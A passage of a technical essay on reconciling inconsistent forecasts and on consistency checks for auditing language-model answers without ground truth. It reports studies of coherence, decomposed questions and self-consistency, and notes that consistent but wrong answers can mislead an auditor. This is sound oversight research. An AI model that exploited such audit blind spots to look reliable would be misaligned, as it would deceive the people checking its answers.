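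$$\mathrm{E}\,\|y - \tilde{y}\|^2 = \|SG\,b + (SGS - S)\,\bar{x}\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}(y - \tilde{y})$$

The term with $\bar{x}$ is bias that the method itself creates, for example when top-down shares are wrong. It is zero for bottom-up, least squares and MinT, because for them $SGS = S$. The bias after reconciliation is then $SG\,b$, so these methods change a bias in the same way as any other error.

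Suppose the coast forecast is 12 too high on average and the other two are unbiased. Least squares reduces the coast forecast's bias to 8, but makes the mountain forecast 4 too low and the total 4 too high on average. The sum of the squared biases falls from 144 to 96, but two unbiased forecasts become biased. If every forecast is 10% too high, the biases already add up, so reconciliation doesn't change them.

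MinT can even increase the overall bias. Suppose the national forecast is 12 too high and the regional forecasts are unbiased, but $W$ again gives each regional forecast four times the variance of the national one. MinT lowers the national forecast by 1.33 and raises each regional forecast by 5.33. The sum of the squared biases grows from 144 to 171, whereas least squares would reduce it to 96. An answerer who is very consistent but wrong could cause a similar increase in bias if the auditor mistakes consistency for accuracy.

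Past errors can prevent such mistakes when the bias was already present in the past. Wang and colleagues simulated a hierarchy with four parts, two subtotals and a total, and deliberately spoiled the forecasts of one part. The table shows the change in root mean squared error one step ahead, averaged over 500 simulations:

| Level | Bottom-up | Least squares | Structural scaling | MinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
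| Total | +57.8% | +0.6% | +7.3% | −0.4% |
| Subtotals | +58.2% | +7.1% | +15.6% | +0.7% |
| Parts | 0.0% | −7.6% | −6.9% | −32.9% |
| All series | +27.0% | −2.1% | +1.9% | −17.5% |

MinT was the only method that used past errors and the only one that achieved a large improvement. Least squares and structural scaling improved the parts on average, but they did so by passing some of the spoiled forecast's error up to the subtotals. An auditor without ground truth would have to use least squares, structural scaling or a similar method.

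Wang and colleagues also let the program leave out forecasts. One version kept the spoiled forecast in only 19% of the simulations but always kept the forecast for the other part of the same subtotal, because subtracting it from the subtotal gives a replacement for the spoiled one. Leaving out forecasts this way increased the overall reduction in error from 12.4% to 17.3% for a method that used past error variances but no covariances.

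With enough past outcomes, reconciliation can correct forecasts that are all too high or all too low. *Learning Optimal Projection for Forecast Reconciliation of Hierarchical Time Series* (Tsiourvas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two forecasts that should be equal, 2 and 3, when the truth is 1. Least squares gives 2.5. Weights of 2 and −1 give the correct value, 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, which lies outside the range of the two forecasts. Such weights could also help when a judge's two answers are both too low. But they make sense only if past outcomes show that the second forecast usually overshoots by twice as much as the first, since a single pair of numbers would fit many other explanations.

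### When a question comes up only once

AI oversight often lacks the record of forecast errors that MinT needs to estimate $W$. Measuring a forecast error requires knowing the outcome. If a model answers a hard question once and nobody can check the answer, there are no measured errors to use.

A long record of residuals can't replace the missing errors. Wickramasuriya and colleagues showed that a closely related covariance matrix, which the original regression method needed, is impossible to estimate in practice because different matrices fit the same data. A small case makes the reason clear. Suppose residuals from the two regions and the stated total have averaged zero over many months, with a variance of 9. If the errors are independent, the three error variances must add up to 9, but many combinations do:

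| Variance for the total and each region | Reconciled regions | Reconciled total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 4 | 55.56 and 45.56 | 101.11 |
| 3, 3 and 3 | 56.67 and 46.67 | 103.33 |
| 7, 1 and 1 | 58.89 and 48.89 | 107.78 |

More months of residuals would help to estimate the 9 more precisely but would not help to choose between the rows. Allowing for correlated errors makes the problem worse, because $W$ then has six unknown entries.

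One option is to assume a $W$. Least squares assumes equal, independent errors. Structural scaling gives the total twice the variance of each region, which leads to 57.5, 47.5 and 105. That could be reasonable if whoever gave the total had added up rough regional guesses, but not if they had read it from a reliable register. An auditor could instead report the range of possible totals. With independent errors, every choice of $W$ puts the total between 100 and 110, and the choice doesn't matter if a decision would be the same anywhere in that range.

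Another option is to use the spread of a model's repeated answers, but that misses any error the model makes every time. If a model wrongly answered 100 every time, its estimated variance would be zero, and MinT would treat its answer as a known total.

A third is to estimate $W$ from similar questions with known answers. Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Modeling the uncertainty on the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation*. They use the errors of very simple forecasts, such as repeating last month's figure or the figure for the same month a year earlier, to make a first guess at $W$ for more sophisticated forecasts, then update it with the sophisticated forecasts' own errors. Including the correlations between the simple forecasts' errors gave better probability forecasts than including only the variances, so one method's errors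 contained useful information about another's.

But both methods forecast the same series, and Carrara and colleagues knew the past outcomes. It is less clear that $W$ would carry over from one subject to another, since coherence weights for human judges worked better on the questions used to set them than on unrelated ones. An auditor would do better to pick a random sample of the questions at hand and pay for correct answers to those. This is expensive, but for the company with four regions and a stated total, $W$ has only 15 distinct entries, and a rough estimate may show that one answerer is much less reliable than the rest. The auditor could also use the sample to estimate each answerer's average error and subtract it before reconciling.

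### Keeping the residuals

Reconciliation removes the evidence that the original answers disagreed. Least squares turns parts of 60 and 50 and a total of 100 into 56.67, 46.67 and 103.33. It would give the same result if the parts were 53.33 and 43.33 and the total 106.67, where the parts fall short by 10, or if the forecasts had been 56.67, 46.67 and 103.33 to begin with. Someone who sees only the reconciled figures can't tell these cases apart.

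The standard MinT intervals, which give a range for each outcome, don't show the disagreement either. Their width depends on $W$ but not on the residual, so for a given $W$, two forecasters who disagree strongly get the same stated uncertainty as two who agree. The intervals are also never wider than those of the base forecasts.

Carrara and colleagues' method avoids this by treating $W$ itself as uncertain. An unusually large residual suggests that the forecasts may be less reliable than the record implied, so the method widens the intervals. It multiplies the variance by a factor proportional to

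$$1 + \frac{r^2}{Q}$$

where $r$ is the residual and $Q$ is roughly the typical squared residual times the number of observations that the record is worth. If the record is worth 20 observations and the residual is three times its typical size, the variance is 45% larger than it would be with no residual, and the interval is about 20% wider. With a record worth 200 observations, the interval would be only about 2% wider, because there is much less doubt about $W$.

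Carrara and colleagues compared their method with MinT on tourism in Australia and in the 26 Swiss cantons. The reconciled forecasts were about equally accurate, but the intervals were more reliable. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the outcome in the Australian data:

| Data | Past observations | MinT | Carrara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 55 | 88% | 90% |
| Monthly | 110 | 91% | 92% |
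| Quarterly | 25 | 86% | 92% |
| Quarterly | 40 | 87% | 93% |

Both methods were overconfident, but MinT more so, especially with quarterly data. In the Swiss data, the new method came closer to 95% for the national total and every canton.

An auditor who reconciles AI answers should therefore store the original answers, the residual and the weights with the reconciled figures. Averaging many residuals can reveal a bias that is not visible in a single one. If some correct answers become known later, the auditor can compare them with the original answers to estimate $W$, which is not possible from the reconciled figures alone.

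## Experiments with language models: consistency of separately asked forecasts

Researchers who test people for consistency have to keep related questions apart and hope that participants don't remember their earlier answers. With a language model, they can ask each question in a new session, where the model has no access to its earlier answers. This makes separate answers easy to collect, and since 2023 researchers have used them to measure how often models contradict themselves and whether more consistent models are also more accurate.

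### Chess, sports records and bail

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed consistency tests for models whose answers people can't judge. Each test uses a rule about how the correct answers to related questions must be related. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that hold without exception. These rules miss many errors, but every violation of them reveals a real error.

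They began with chess, where computers already play far better than people. The program Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Some changes to a position shouldn't affect its rating, such as rotating a board that has no pawns, or playing a move when it is the only legal one. The table shows how often the two ratings differed:

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
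|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' pieces | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large mismatches were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, the program put Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at 0% after its own recommended move. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to increase the mismatch. It found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. An auditor who checks a random sample of questions may therefore greatly underestimate how inconsistent a model is on the questions that expose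 its weaknesses.

Language models of the time failed much simpler checks. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes forecast a worse sports record for a later year than for an earlier one, although a record can only improve. GPT-3.5-turbo was also sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes. Bail decisions are hard to check against ground truth because nobody finds out whether a suspect who stayed in jail would have offended again.

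### Ten checks on forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistency predicts accuracy, which required questions with known outcomes. They took 242 questions that resolved between May and August 2024 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. They took another 1,000 from a larger set that a language model had written from news articles about events in July and August 2024. All the events took place after the forecasting models' training data ended.

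GPT-4o then turned these questions into logically related sets. From "Will A happen?" and "Will B happen?" it might write "Will both happen?" and "Will either happen?". A model scored pairs of questions for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check to avoid unrelated combinations, such as the value of SpaceX given a good rice harvest in Sri Lanka. A further step rejected sets whose wording didn't match the intended logic. Most models answered 500 sets for each of ten checks, with every question asked separately.

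The main measure of inconsistency is again a guaranteed profit, but the bets differ from the fixed-price tickets in de Finetti's theorem. A trader can move the model's stated probability for an event from $p$ to $q$, and receives $\log(q/p)$ if the event happens and $\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives an event probability $a$ and its opposite probability $b$. A trader who moves these to $q$ and $1-q$ gains

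$$\log\frac{q}{a} + \log\frac{q}{1-b} \quad\text{or}\quad \log\frac{1-q}{1-a} + \log\frac{1-q}{b}$$

depending on whether the event happens. The guaranteed profit is largest when the two amounts are equal, which gives

$$V(a, b) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.6, the trader moves them to about 0.45 and 0.55 and gains 0.01 whichever outcome occurs. Paleka and colleagues count any set of answers that allows a profit of at least 0.01 as a failure. The measure gives more weight to inconsistencies near certainty. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.90, which is as far from 1 as the 1.10 in the first example, but they allow a profit of 0.057.

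A second, "frequentist" measure compares the model's answers with those of a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. The difference is measured in standard deviations.

The models were 2024 versions of GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the sets from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news. These failure rates are now mainly of historical interest because the models of 2026 are far better, but the comparison with accuracy still matters.

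### Whether consistent models forecast better

For each of the ten checks, the table gives the correlation across models between the average guaranteed profit and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Condition | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A) + P(\text{not }A) = 1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | $P(A) = P(A\text{ reworded})$ | 0.57 | 0.13 |
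| Consequence | $P(A) \le P(B)$ if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | $P(A) + P(B) = P(A\text{ or }B) + P(A\text{ and }B)$ | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | $P(A\text{ and }B)$ lies between $P(A) + P(B) - 1$ (or 0) and the smaller of $P(A)$, $P(B)$ | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | $P(A\text{ or }B)$ lies between the larger of $P(A)$, $P(B)$ and $P(A) + P(B)$ (or 1) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | $P(A\text{ or }B) = P(A) + P(B\text{ but not }A)$ | 0.20 | 0.63 |
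| Conditional | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A\text{ and }B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A\text{ and }B) = P(A\text{, }B\text{ and }C)$ | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Total probability | $P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not }B)\,P(\text{not }B)$ | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Results on the conditional check tracked accuracy closely on both sets of questions. Results on the negation check also tracked accuracy on one set, but on the other the more consistent models tended to be less accurate. The law of total probability, the check most like decomposition, was almost no help in predicting accuracy, though with the frequentist measure its correlation with accuracy was 0.77 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.06 on news questions.

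These differences may arise partly because a forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and total-probability checks. That forecaster passes seven of the ten checks overall. It fails the conditional check (0.25 against 0.5), the double conditional (0.125 against 0.5) and the "but" check (0.5 against 1), which are the three with the highest correlations on the news questions. A model that gives answers closer to 50% when it knows little would look consistent on the other seven.

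Paleka and colleagues warn that better models may simply be both more accurate and more consistent. They compared the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, and found correlations of 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for those from news. The combined guaranteed profit correlated with the Brier scores only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49, though the frequentist measure reached 0.85 and 0.66. These figures all come from variants of eight models, excluding any that scored worse than always answering 50%. When the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to pass particular checks, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. In a study that Andrews cites, Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on the outcomes of forecasts, and its violations of these same checks became smaller, which also points to a common cause.

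Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship between consistency and accuracy with newer models. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of the 14 return ranges described earlier, for two stocks on each of 50 trading dates. They gave each model the last 60 daily returns without the company's name and asked each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Since the profit can't exceed the largest error in any one answer, the worst of Mistral's 14 answers was off by at least 19.9 percentage points on average. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings by Brier score and by guaranteed profit had a correlation of 0.91.

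Coherence separated the models more clearly than accuracy did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had significantly different profits but only 32 had significantly different Brier scores, because daily stock returns are noisy. This makes coherence attractive for comparing models when outcomes are scarce. However, several models' training data ran past the test dates. A model that had memorized the returns would be both accurate and coherent, which could inflate the correlation. An auditor also can't use a correlation across models to determine whether a particular answer is biased, or in which direction.

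### Remarks, repetition and linked questions

Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B in more detail by adding one of seven user remarks that had little or no bearing on the forecast. Most of the remarks, including one about having had coffee that morning, made the answers significantly less coherent. Incoherence rose most when the user said they felt optimistic about the stock, or that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Some remarks raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

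A remark like this could cause incoherence if, for example, it moved every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. An event at 40% would rise to 43% and its opposite would rise from 60% to 61%, so the two would add up to 104%. If the remark instead shifted probability consistently from losses to gains, the total would stay at 100%.

Useful information could also make the answers less coherent. Adding the day's headline about the company raised the profit considerably. So did telling the model to count past returns in each range and adjust from there. Simply giving the model the counts lowered the profit.

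Averaging over five repetitions helped only slightly, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. Most of the incoherence therefore came from bias, not random noise.

The choice of questions also affected the profit. Asking about more events can only raise the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of equal size. In a "linked" set, the questions about two stocks included every part of some event. For example, they might split the chance that stock A falls sharply by what stock B does. In a "dispersed" set, the parts belonged to different events, and no event had all its parts included. The average profit was 0.001 higher for linked sets than for dispersed sets when the parts came from two stocks, and 0.002 higher when they came from two days. These differences are large compared with the model's profit of 0.002 on the basic questions. An auditor who can ask only a few subquestions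 will therefore probably learn more from a complete split of one answer than from scattered parts of several.

### Finding a bias in the form of the question

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used the rules of probability to trace a bias to a particular kind of question. They tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, on 160 items with three possible labels. Some items asked whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label X, they asked Jev separately whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two.

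Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the probabilities for "the label is X" should average one third across the labels, whichever label is right. Jev's averaged 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. The probabilities for "one of the other two" and "not X" should both average two thirds. Jev's were 0.043 too low for the first and 0.007 too high for the second. So when Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "not X" added up to more than 1, the excess came mainly from the plain statement rather than from the word "not".

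This works because each form of question has its own known total, like the crossed totals for regions and reporting forms. A total reveals only the average bias. The excess also grows with the number of labels. Forecasts for a statement and its opposite missed a sum of 1 by 0.064 on average, while forecasts for the three labels added up to 1.14. The British intelligence analysts showed the same pattern more strongly.

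Li and colleagues put the same questions to the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and found that the apparent bias depended on how they read its answers. When they used the probability that its first word would be "yes", it rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to write a probability, it accepted both in 47 pairs and rejected both in only 10.

### Asking separately and asking together

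In most of these experiments the model answered one question per session. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing events with little logical connection made the answers less coherent than asking about each one alone.

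Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same pattern in questions about politics, technology and other public events. They tested three models on 30 scenarios each, checking whether probabilities added up, whether a broader event was rated at least as likely as a narrower one, and whether equivalent descriptions received the same answer. In separate chats, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one dialogue, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios.

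Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a common set of beliefs that persists across conversations. Measurements of the models' internal states suggest that their beliefs may fit together better than their stated answers do. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained a classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity the probability that a statement is true, false or neither. Across 12 models, the typical adjustment needed to make the probabilities for pairs of statements coherent was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. But the classifier was trained on statements with known answers, so some of the coherence may have come from that training rather than from the models.

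Giving separately asked models information about the rest of a question helps less than asking everything together. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studied systems that send each part of a question to a different model, much as decomposed oversight would. In one condition, each model saw only its own part. In the other, it also saw the remaining possibilities, the rule that all the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other models' first answers. With this extra information, the average distance from the nearest coherent answers fell from 0.52 to 0.30. The distance fell in 16 of the 20 cases and grew in three, and none became fully coherent.

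Jev is an exception. It accepts several questions in one request, but when Li and colleagues sent all ten questions about an item together, its answers changed no more than they did between two identical requests. TypeSafe hasn't published how the model works, so it's unclear whether Jev processes the questions together. Putting questions in one request evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will take its answer to one into account when answering another.

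### Whether joint asking removes the error or the evidence

There are two possible explanations for why forecasts are more consistent when the questions are asked together. Seeing all the questions may lead the model to think more carefully and notice a mistake, or the model may choose a few numbers and calculate the rest from them. In the second case, Andrews and Sarkar's 14 stock forecasts would pass every check even if the model had guessed the four probabilities that determine them.

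Researchers have to measure accuracy to tell these explanations apart, and the results are mixed. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked the small model Gemma 2 9B about dice, for which the correct probabilities can be calculated. When the model gave probabilities for an event and its opposite separately, their sum differed from 1 by 0.14 on average. When it gave both together, this mismatch almost disappeared and the mean squared error fell from 0.093 to about 0.07. However, the joint prompt let the model reason before answering, while the separate prompts asked for an intuitive judgement, so the reasoning may account for some or all of the gain.

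*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports the opposite result. GPT-5.1 received a group of related questions with initial forecasts, and was told to revise the forecasts to satisfy every constraint while best representing its judgement. The revised forecasts satisfied every constraint, but their Brier score worsened by 4%, from 0.152 to 0.158. An auditor who checked only the revised forecasts for consistency would have found no fault in them, even though they were less accurate than the inconsistent originals.

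Showing a model someone else's forecast has a similar effect. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), language models forecast events either from the question alone or after seeing an outside probability. Seeing it lowered the average disagreement between the model's forecast and the outside probability by 43%, from 0.126 to 0.072, but improved the models' Brier score by only 4%, from 0.102 to 0.098. When the two forecasts were combined, the weight on the model's forecast also fell by about half, from 0.133 to 0.063, which suggests that it added less independent information. Agreement between the two forecasts became a poor guide to the accuracy of either once the model had seen the outside probability.

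An auditor should therefore ask the questions separately first and record the mismatch before showing any model the whole set. A joint answer may still be useful, particularly if the model can reason about it, but its coherence is weak evidence of accuracy. Comparing the joint answers with the separate ones shows which answers the model changed to make the set consistent.

### Correcting separate answers and scoring the result

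The alternative is to leave the questions separate and correct the answers by calculation. For the forecasts that GPT-5.1 made worse, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* also replaced the originals with the nearest coherent set, which lowered the Brier score by 2.8%, from 0.152 to 0.147. Both methods produced coherent forecasts from the same starting point, but only the nearest set is guaranteed not to raise the total penalty.

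The correction method matters even for two answers. Zhu and colleagues divided each pair of dice probabilities by their sum, a common shortcut. This removed nearly all of the incoherence but didn't improve accuracy. The mean squared error rose from 0.093 to 0.101 on the test questions, which could be due to chance. On the larger set used for training, the increase was small but statistically significant. Dividing by the sum can increase the error because it doesn't generally give the nearest coherent pair. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to an event and 0.4 to its opposite, and the correct values are 0.95 and 0.05. The total squared error is 0.145. Subtracting 0.1 from each answer gives the nearest coherent pair, 0.7 and 0.3, and reduces the error to 0.125. Dividing both by 1.2 gives 0.67 and 0.33 and raises the error to 0.161.

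In the main experiment, Kotawala tested the correction on 1,876 sets of related questions answered by four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Kotawala first corrected each model's own answers to be coherent, then took the answer to each question from one of the four models at random, so any remaining inconsistency came from combining models. It appeared in 94% of the sets whose probabilities had to add up to 1, 66% of those with an event and its opposite, 43% of those about "A or B" and 33% of those about "A and B". With stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the average distance from coherence for sets whose probabilities had to add up to 1 fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98% of these sets were still incoherent.

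Combining different models caused only part of this distance. When Kotawala used four runs of the same model instead, 22% to 60% of it remained, depending on the kind of question. An auditor therefore can't avoid the problem just by sending every subquestion to copies of one model.

Correcting the combined answers improved the Brier score by 0.014 for an event and its opposite, 0.008 for "A and B" and 0.005 for probabilities that had to add up to 1. A second calculation in the same paper gives an average improvement of 0.018 across all the questions, which is larger than any of these three figures, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Nearly all of the gain came from the most inconsistent sets. The least consistent quarter improved by 0.054, while the more consistent half had no measurable improvement.

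For "A or B", the correction worsened the Brier score by 0.003. That difference could normally be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the correction is guaranteed not to worsen the score when outcomes obey the logic. Some recorded outcomes must therefore have broken the rule that "A or B" is true exactly when at least one of the two is. Kotawala attributes this to errors in the records. Loosely worded subquestions can also break the rule, and the correction then moves accurate answers to satisfy a false relation.

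The gains are also averages over all the answers in a set. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proves that no correction made without knowing the outcomes can guarantee a better score on any particular question, because the original answer may already be the correct probability. This limit matters when a decision depends on a single subquestion.

Kotawala warns that corrected answers can be confidently wrong in exactly the cases where the models disagreed most. In one example, four models each estimated a different sector's chance of producing the largest IPO of a US AI start-up in 2026. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the models did not have this information, and their probabilities added up to 2.5 instead of 1. The correction subtracts about 0.375 from each probability, although the models may have overestimated by very different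 amounts.

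## Experiments with language models: comparing direct and decomposed answers

The answers to many subquestions in decomposed oversight are names, dates or numbers, so the rules of probability don't apply to them. An auditor can still check whether the answer built from them matches a direct answer to the whole question.

### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose a model answers "Eleanor Roosevelt" when asked directly who was First Lady at the end of World War 2, but in two further calls names Harry Truman as President at that time and Bess Truman as his wife. The direct answer conflicts with the decomposed one, and it is wrong because Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, before Germany or Japan surrendered. But the mismatch alone doesn't show which answer is wrong, since a model could also make its mistake in the steps.

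Bottman and colleagues call agreement between the two final answers operadic consistency, after operads, which are algebraic structures that describe how operations feed into one another. For answers in words, they find the share of each answer's words that also appear in the other, then take the harmonic mean of the two shares. "Bess Truman" and "Bess Wallace Truman" share two words, which is all of the first answer and two-thirds of the second, so the score is 0.8. A score of 0.5 or more counts as agreement, so the rule wrongly counts "Eleanor Roosevelt" and "Franklin Roosevelt" as agreeing, because they score exactly 0.5.

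Vaguely worded subquestions also cause false alarms. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "Greek mythology" when asked directly which mythology the birthplace of Eutychides, an ancient Greek sculptor, belongs to. When the question was split into steps, the model first named his birthplace, the city of Sicyon, and was then asked what Sicyon is a part of. It answered "Corinthia", the surrounding region, which is reasonable because that subquestion didn't mention mythology.

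### Agreement and accuracy in twelve models

Bottman and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, on four public question sets. They used 403 to 625 questions from each set, all of which annotators had split into two steps. As a comparison, they had each model answer the whole question ten times with step-by-step reasoning and some randomness, and measured how well the ten answers agreed. The table shows how closely each kind of agreement tracked accuracy across the twelve models:

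| Question set | Correlation for direct and assembled answers (3 calls) | Correlation for repeated answers (10 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| MuSiQue | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| StrategyQA | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| DROP | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Repeated sampling did equally well on two sets but much worse on the others. A model that makes the same mistake every time is as consistent as one that answers correctly every time, but splitting the question may lead the mistaken model to a different answer.

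The check also helped to identify which answers to trust. Bottman and colleagues measured how often a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be half the time for a useless score. Adding the direct-versus-assembled comparison to three repeated answers raised this figure by 9 to 16 percentage points. They describe the two methods as using equal compute, but the combined score needs six calls and the baseline only three. When each signal was used alone, which is a fairer comparison, the three-call check predicted correctness better than agreement among ten repeated answers on all four sets, though only narrowly on DROP. Semantic entropy, another measure of the spread of ten answers, did better than the check on StrategyQA and DROP.

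The gains were smaller for five reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. For these models, another model extracted the two steps from the reasoning. The ranking figure was 5 to 13 points higher than with three repeated answers. Compared with ten repeated answers, the gains on StrategyQA and DROP could have been due to chance. The check still caught some striking errors. When asked who the female star of *Gone with the Wind* was married to, Cogito v2.1 named Clark Gable, her co-star. In its decomposed answer, it identified Vivien Leigh and then listed her two husbands.

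All these tests used chains of two steps, so they don't show how well the check works on the longer, branching decompositions that oversight would need. Getting the steps from annotators is expensive, and the extraction program had to discard some of the reasoning because it contained no clear subquestion. Steps taken from a model's own reasoning may also repeat the assumption that caused its error.

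### When splitting no longer raises accuracy

People usually split questions into subquestions to get better answers, but they can also do it to check answers. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested both uses on nine models and 1,433 questions from six datasets. The models answered each question from memory in three ways: directly, with all the subquestions in one prompt, and with each subquestion in a separate call. The researchers checked every decomposition by hand, and another model judged whether the final answers matched.

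The table compares direct answers with those assembled from answers to separate subquestions for two of the models. "Errors flagged" is the share of wrong direct answers that conflicted with the assembled answer.

| Question set | Llama 3.3 70B: direct accuracy | Assembled accuracy | Errors flagged | GPT-5.1: direct accuracy | Assembled accuracy | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 46% | 68% | 81% | 85% | 87% | 47% |
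| FRAMES | 27% | 41% | 91% | 72% | 66% | 70% |
| Mintaka | 62% | 74% | 77% | 86% | 82% | 39% |
| MuSiQue | 24% | 31% | 82% | 54% | 46% | 60% |

Splitting the question made Llama more accurate on all four sets but made GPT-5.1 less accurate on three. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash gained little or nothing. GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models were the strongest in the test, though all three are now more than a year old.

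The check flagged a larger share of Llama's errors partly because Llama's direct and assembled answers rarely agreed. On FRAMES they matched for only 24% of the questions, so the check flagged most of its answers, right or wrong. GPT-5.1's answers matched far more often, which makes a mismatch more informative but leaves more errors undetected. On MuSiQue, its two answers agreed on 60% of the questions, and about 31% of those answers were wrong.

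Madhwal and colleagues propose that a model reply "I don't know" whenever its direct and decomposed answers conflict, a rule they call disagreement-based abstention. On MuSiQue, one of six datasets, the rule caught 60% of GPT-5.1's errors, but about a third of the answers it would withhold were correct. Sampling seven answers and abstaining unless at least four agreed caught only 5% of the errors. Repeated sampling is much more competitive with a stricter threshold. With the threshold tuned on three of the datasets, it separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the decomposition check did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On CRAG, another of the datasets, the check found only 37% of GPT-5.1's errors, and simply asking the model whether it was sure worked better.

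Finding a conflict rarely identifies the correct answer. When GPT-5.1's direct answer differed from its decomposed answer, given with all the subquestions in one prompt, both were wrong in 67% of cases. Only the direct answer was right in 18%, and only the decomposed answer in 15%. An auditor who always switched to the decomposed answer would not be right more often. One question was about the area of the most populous city in Punjab. The model answered 159 square kilometres directly and 1,772 in steps, after naming Lahore, while the answer key listed 310. Both India and Pakistan have a Punjab, so the model's two answers may refer to different cities.

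Automatic decomposition would add some false alarms. In a manual check, 103 of 120 decompositions by Qwen2.5 72B preserved the meaning of the question. An auditor who used all 120 would test the wrong relation about one time in seven.

### Repeated answers that agree on a mistake

Checking whether repeated answers agree can miss a large share of errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 people on a graduate course had models answer each question 50 times. The questions included GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four answer options each. In 77% of the GPT-4.1 runs on this set, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement runs. Some questions may have had faulty answer keys, but that is unlikely to explain so many errors.

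Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the same data to study these wrong majorities. They used other runs on each question to estimate the model's preference for each wrong answer, then simulated runs by drawing every answer independently according to those preferences. When GPT-4.1's most common answer on GPQA was wrong, about 87% of its answers matched it, compared with about 79% in the simulation. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly across the three wrong options, the figure would have been under 40%.

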